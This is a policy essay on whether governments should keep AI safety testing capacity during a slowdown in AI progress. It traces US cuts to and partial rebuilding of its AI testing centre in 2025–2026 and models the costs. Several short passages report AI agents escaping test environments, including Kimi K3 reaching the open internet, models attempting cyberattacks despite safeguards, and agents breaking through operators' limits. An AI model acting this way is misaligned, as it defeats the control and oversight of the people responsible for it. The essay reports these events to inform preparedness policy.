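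Warnings are more persuasive when they go against the speaker's interests. In September 2026, Kahn reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers from faster AI progress, called for mandatory safety rules and said he hoped the industry would slow down. But David Sacks treats similar warnings from Anthropic as a regulatory capture strategy, and companies would face the same suspicion after a plateau. Officials don't have to decide whether to trust a company's motives if they run their own tests, but they need to have kept staff who can do that.

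### Waiting for a crisis

If governments ignore early signs, a disaster may still make them act. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid international progress on governance may become possible only after an AI crisis. The United States and China now put national advantage ahead of cooperation, but a crisis could weaken opposition to binding rules in both countries.

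Those who think preparedness could be rebuilt in time point to earlier crises. The Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping one another after them. The financial crisis of 2008 led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board. But the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957, and existing central banks and finance ministries led the financial response. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones. Even with those institutions in place, the main American banking law passed only in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

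Their other cases support the same conclusion. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The country's new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response, and a researcher stopped the attack that evening by buying an internet domain name. Some hospital trusts had shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. Britain reformed its arrangements afterwards, but little changed internationally because no global body had the authority to lead. During Covid-19 the World Health Organization tried to coordinate governments, but they mostly acted independently.

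The three cases suggest that anyone who hopes to rebuild preparedness after a crisis should keep some institutions running before it. They were chosen for their variety, so they can't show how often crises lead to good policy. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, and they want draft treaties ready for governments to sign.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that a useful crisis will come. AI companies' safeguards may stop amateurs from doing minor damage, so that the first serious incident comes from a well-equipped group and is very large. Near misses rarely make headlines, although the American government's reaction to Claude Mythos in 2026 suggests that a demonstration can sometimes be enough to prompt a response. Job losses may build too gradually for any one month to seem like an emergency.

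People may also fail to connect a disaster with AI. A cyberattack that used AI could look like the work of an unusually skilled gang, and investigators might establish the truth only after politicians had moved on. Attributing cyberattacks can be slow, and the American and British governments took seven months to formally blame North Korea for WannaCry. Leicht proposes getting better at detecting AI's role in crimes and accidents, a capacity that a government would have to maintain in advance.

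Leicht also worries that the first crisis will lead to the wrong policy. In the 1930s the French saw the danger from Germany and built the Maginot Line, and in 1940 the German army went around it. Similarly, a scandal over deepfakes could produce laws on fake videos that do nothing about dangerous research. Leicht suspects that later crises will change fewer minds because politicians will already have taken sides.

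Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought smaller disasters far more likely than a catastrophe, which is some reason to expect smaller ones first. But if a government rebuilds its preparedness only after a disaster, it will be too late to prevent that one. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the first disaster will be much less serious than those that might follow.

### When is waiting safe?

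A government can safely wait if rebuilding takes less time than the warning it gets. It doesn't know either length exactly, so it has to estimate its chance of finishing in time. Suppose the warning could be anywhere from 6 to 24 months, with every length equally likely, and preparedness is useless if it arrives late. A government that needs 18 months to rebuild then has a one in three chance of being ready. In the worked example, closing everything becomes the better choice once that chance reaches 80%, which would require rebuilding in under ten months.

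Suppose $200 million a year pays for a small core of staff who watch for renewed progress and keep the methods, contacts and draft rules up to date. If this halves rebuild time to nine months, the chance of being ready rises to 83%.

| Policy during the plateau | Expected yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full programme | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
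| Keep a core | $8.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Close everything | $3.3 billion | Nothing | $3.3 billion |

Keeping the core is only slightly better here than keeping the full programme, and slightly different assumptions would reverse their order. For example, the full programme would come out ahead if the resumptions with the least warning also did the most damage. Closing everything is clearly worse than either, even though it costs nothing.

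In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should spread their work across the possible dates. In a plateau, that means deciding which measures to keep by how long they would take to restore. A government could let a reporting duty lapse if it kept the legal power to bring it back within three months and had another way of learning about unreleased models. It could also put off writing detailed rules until it had seen the new systems. But experienced testers take more than a year to replace, and safety research and strong protection against theft take several years to rebuild, so a government that waited for visible progress before restoring them would probably be too late.

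## What happened when the United States cut back and then rebuilt?

The closest thing to a real test of rebuilding took place in the United States. In the first half of 2025, the federal government dropped or scaled back several of its AI safety measures. That August, two White House advisers said fears of fast-advancing AI had proved mistaken. In April 2026, a new model alarmed the same administration, which then tried to restore some of what it had cut.

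The US episode is an imperfect test of what would happen in a plateau, because AI progress never stopped and the first cuts came months before anyone in the White House spoke of a slowdown. But it shows how long one government took to restore different kinds of preparedness once it wanted them back.

### The cuts of early 2025

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump considered this too burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. The government later dropped the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, though complying with it would have cost companies very little.

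In February 2025, news spread of coming layoffs at the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created in November 2023, and at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, told Fortune (2025) that the layoffs would save a "trivial" amount of money and do "immense" harm to national security.

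The cuts seem to have been mostly politically motivated. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considered the institute's loss of capacity unsurprising, because the Biden administration had set it up as part of an approach that put reducing risks ahead of growth. A new administration with the opposite priorities had little reason to protect the institute, however fast it expected AI to progress.

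In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in government. Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

The centre kept testing models. It published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and kept the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave it the new task of checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party propaganda. The government had given up some of its staff and its right to demand test results from companies, but it had kept a small team that knew how to run tests.

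### GPT-5 and the talk of a slowdown

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, disappointed many people. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Sacks's reasons. He argued that the leading models were performing about equally well, whereas pessimists had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave all others behind. He added that open models, which anyone can download, offered most of the capability at a fraction of the price, and that people still had to prompt AI models and check their work. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

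Most of this concerned who was ahead in AI and what models could do without supervision. Sacks did not claim that progress had stopped, and he said the situation could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong".

Other writers disputed this within weeks. *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap. On METR's time-horizon measure, GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing exponential trend. The launch had gone badly, with a faulty system for choosing between models, tight usage limits and a personality that people disliked. Transformer worried that all this would give people like Sacks "a false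 sense of security".

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, explains why GPT-5 could look like a failure even though it was on trend. OpenAI had released only one intermediate version between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the improvement seemed dramatic. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released several, and other companies' models sometimes took the lead. People who compared GPT-5 with the model they had used the month before saw a small step, although the gain over the original GPT-4 was very large. Mowshowitz also quotes a commentator called Prinz, who pointed out that the impression GPT-5 made depended heavily on which model got the name. OpenAI could have given it to an earlier reasoning model, or saved it for an unreleased one that had just reached gold-medal standard in international mathematics and programming contests.

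Mowshowitz conceded that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. But governments have to plan further ahead than that, and one disappointing model from one company was weak evidence about the next several years.

The sceptics had some evidence. METR itself had just found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but that programmers couldn't use without tidying it up. Thane Ruthenis, replying to Mowshowitz, reported that the best models had done worse than expected when Ruthenis tried them on mathematical research and programming. Ruthenis had become more confident that language models would never amount to AGI, but still gave roughly a 20% chance to a group of outcomes that included transformative AI and human extinction. Asked whether this doubt should change policy, Ruthenis said it largely should not. Someone can therefore expect the current approach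 to level off and still want the government to stay prepared.

Later models showed that progress had continued. Some of the evidence comes from the government's own testers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open model, which a Chinese company released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Ten months after GPT-5's disappointing launch, anyone could download a model about as good as its successor. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, from November 2026, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, saw "no signs of slowing".

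Sacks was right about open models, but that makes a government's task harder. GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyberattack and defence as a model Anthropic had released four months earlier. If open models stay that close behind, a company that withholds a dangerous model gives everyone else a few months to prepare before a similar model may be available to anyone.

### Claude Mythos and the first response

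In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. A criminal with such a model could use those flaws to shut down hospitals or freeze payment networks, so Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations to let defenders start repairing their systems first. CIO Dive reports that the model forced the White House to reconsider the government's role in testing AI.

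The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre that would do much of this testing, then removed him after four days. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

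Burns may have been removed for having worked at Anthropic. The Pentagon was still in its dispute with the company over how the military could use its models. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) writes that many people attribute Burns's removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos.

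On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had also been renegotiated. All this took only about a month after Mythos was announced, partly because CAISI already had two agreements to build on. NIST soon removed the announcement of the new agreements from its website without giving a reason.

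Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a powerful model before a company released it. Technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long, and Trump cancelled the signing, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

### The June order

Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" and to set up classified tests of those models' cyber capabilities. Companies could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The Treasury would also run a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share the software flaws they found and coordinate repairs.

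The process is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, secured the shorter window and resisted officials who wanted to make the reviews mandatory. He and another adviser, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for a clause to stop anyone from using the order to create a licensing system. If the testers need more than 30 days or find a danger that the developer disputes, the order does not prevent the release.

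Industry groups welcomed the result, but some security specialists did not. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology worried that the Treasury would run the clearinghouse, since it specializes in neither AI nor cybersecurity. The obvious candidate was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the administration had weakened it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The administration had made most of these cuts for reasons unrelated to AI, but it now needed CISA for AI as well as its other work.

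### The halt to public reports and the limits on Claude Fable 5

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI would continue to test models and share its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave other agencies work CAISI was already doing.

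There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, but secrecy also has drawbacks. In a letter at the end of June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. According to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), CAISI's earlier reports had revealed serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so American businesses could avoid them, and researchers outside government could build on the centre's findings.

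The same week as the halt, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its newer Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Another company warned the government that foreign adversaries might get around those safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model.

The restriction was short-lived, but according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), it led to the takedown of both models and amounted to a licensing regime that could later apply to other companies. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that included a clause against mandatory licensing and gave the Commerce Department only an advisory role in the new tests.

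Winter and Bullock had predicted that an unprepared government might overreact, and this looks like an example. The classified tests didn't exist yet, so officials acted on a company's tip. But the danger may have been real. People have also asked whether the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic influenced the decision, though the administration's allies deny that it did.

The case is also relevant to critics' fear that preparedness leads to heavy-handed rules. The federal government imposed its harshest restriction of the year under an export power that existed long before CAISI. Closing the testing centre in 2025 would not have prevented the restriction, and officials might have had even less information when they imposed it.

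### July to November

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In the meantime Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for only three weeks, also took charge of the centre.

Some assessments still came out despite the ban on publishing. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment, and later that month the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. But according to Khanna's letter, the centre no longer published what it learned about propaganda in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had asked for that research. Khanna also cited reports that Kimi K3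 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet in August, and asked how the department would deal with such models while its testing centre had no permanent director.

That summer the administration was also working on a programme called Gold Eagle. According to Quartz (2026), it would let the government decide which partners could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This would go well beyond the voluntary reviews in the June order. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump instead asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. He did not explain how the government would check that they complied.

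By October Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains, and CAISI had been renamed again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its task was to coordinate federal policy.

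That month the renamed centre, with the NSA and CISA, issued useful guidance for companies whose AI agents take significant actions without instruction and break through their operators' limits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, from monitoring agents for unexpected activity to shutting them down and telling the government. In August 2025 Sacks had been reassured by the fact that AI models couldn't set their own goals. The guidance doesn't prove him wrong, since an agent can break out of its limits while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, but it does show that the fact was less reassuring than he thought.

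On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre was still far smaller than its British counterpart. It had lost staff, still had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics feared the White House would soften findings that the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

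Like the earlier halt, the one the Associated Press described was only partial. On 24 November the centre published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so the final version will arrive at least ten months after Mythos. Such guidance shows companies how to test models but doesn't identify the dangerous ones for the public.

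### What came back, and how fast

The table measures each part of the recovery from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

| Part of preparedness | What the government did | Time since Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Signed up three more companies by 5 May | About 1 month |
| Review before release | Created a voluntary process on 2 June | About 2 months |
| Classified cyber tests | Gave agencies until about 1 August to set them up | About 4 months, if they met the deadline |
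| Guidance on uncontrolled agents | Published it in October | About 6 months |
| Permanent director | Appointed one who left in July, then relied on an acting director | Still missing after 7 months |
| Regular public test results | Stopped them in June and allowed a few exceptions | Still missing after 7 months |
| Duty to report test results | Left it to companies to volunteer | Not restored |

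The quickest measures needed little more than signatures, while the slow ones required the government to recruit people, keep them, and let them report what they had found. Earlier emergencies followed the same pattern.

The dates also show how much the government relied on Anthropic. Fable 5 became public in the second week of June, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline for setting up their classified tests. CAISI may have examined the model under its own agreement with the company, but the new process came too late for the first model it might have covered. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, the government would have had no time to prepare. It had two months because a private company chose to wait, and a less cautious developer might not have.

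### Did the government react quickly or late?

Those who trust governments to rebuild can find much support in this record. An administration that had rejected AI safety rules on its first day changed course within two months of seeing a danger. It did so without passing a law or building a large agency, and with the support of the companies it wanted to test. The testers also worked quickly, completing their assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release and assessing Kimi K3 in the month it came out. The months of reduced oversight led to no catastrophe.

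But that speed came from a team the administration had kept. When Mythos appeared, CAISI's staff already had methods, computers and contacts at the companies, and their British partners had never stopped working. The record supports keeping a small core through a slowdown. It is poor evidence that closing everything and starting again would work, because the United States never did that.

Critics say the response was late and erratic. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the June order a course correction that couldn't undo "the years wasted" on dismantling the country's cyber defences. Within about four months the government removed one director and lost another, and cancelled an order before signing a weaker one. It also announced testing agreements and then deleted the announcement, and cut off foreign users from a model that its new process had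 not tested. Axios reported that the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director were fighting over who should lead, and that several officials with technical knowledge had left or were about to leave.

The critics have the better case on leadership, staff and published findings, but little of the delay came from the difficulty of rebuilding. The Commerce Department found a well-qualified director within weeks of Mythos and then dismissed him. The centre had the results and could have kept publishing its reports. In both cases the administration chose otherwise. A government with different politics might have restored the same things much faster, so seven months is a poor estimate of how long rebuilding has to take.

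The American case is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to rely on rebuilding. Suppose a government could always rebuild in time if it tried, but there is a 30% chance that political disputes would stop it from trying properly. Rebuilding would then recover 70% of the benefit on average. That is less than the 80% needed in the worked example, so the government would do better to keep its programme running.
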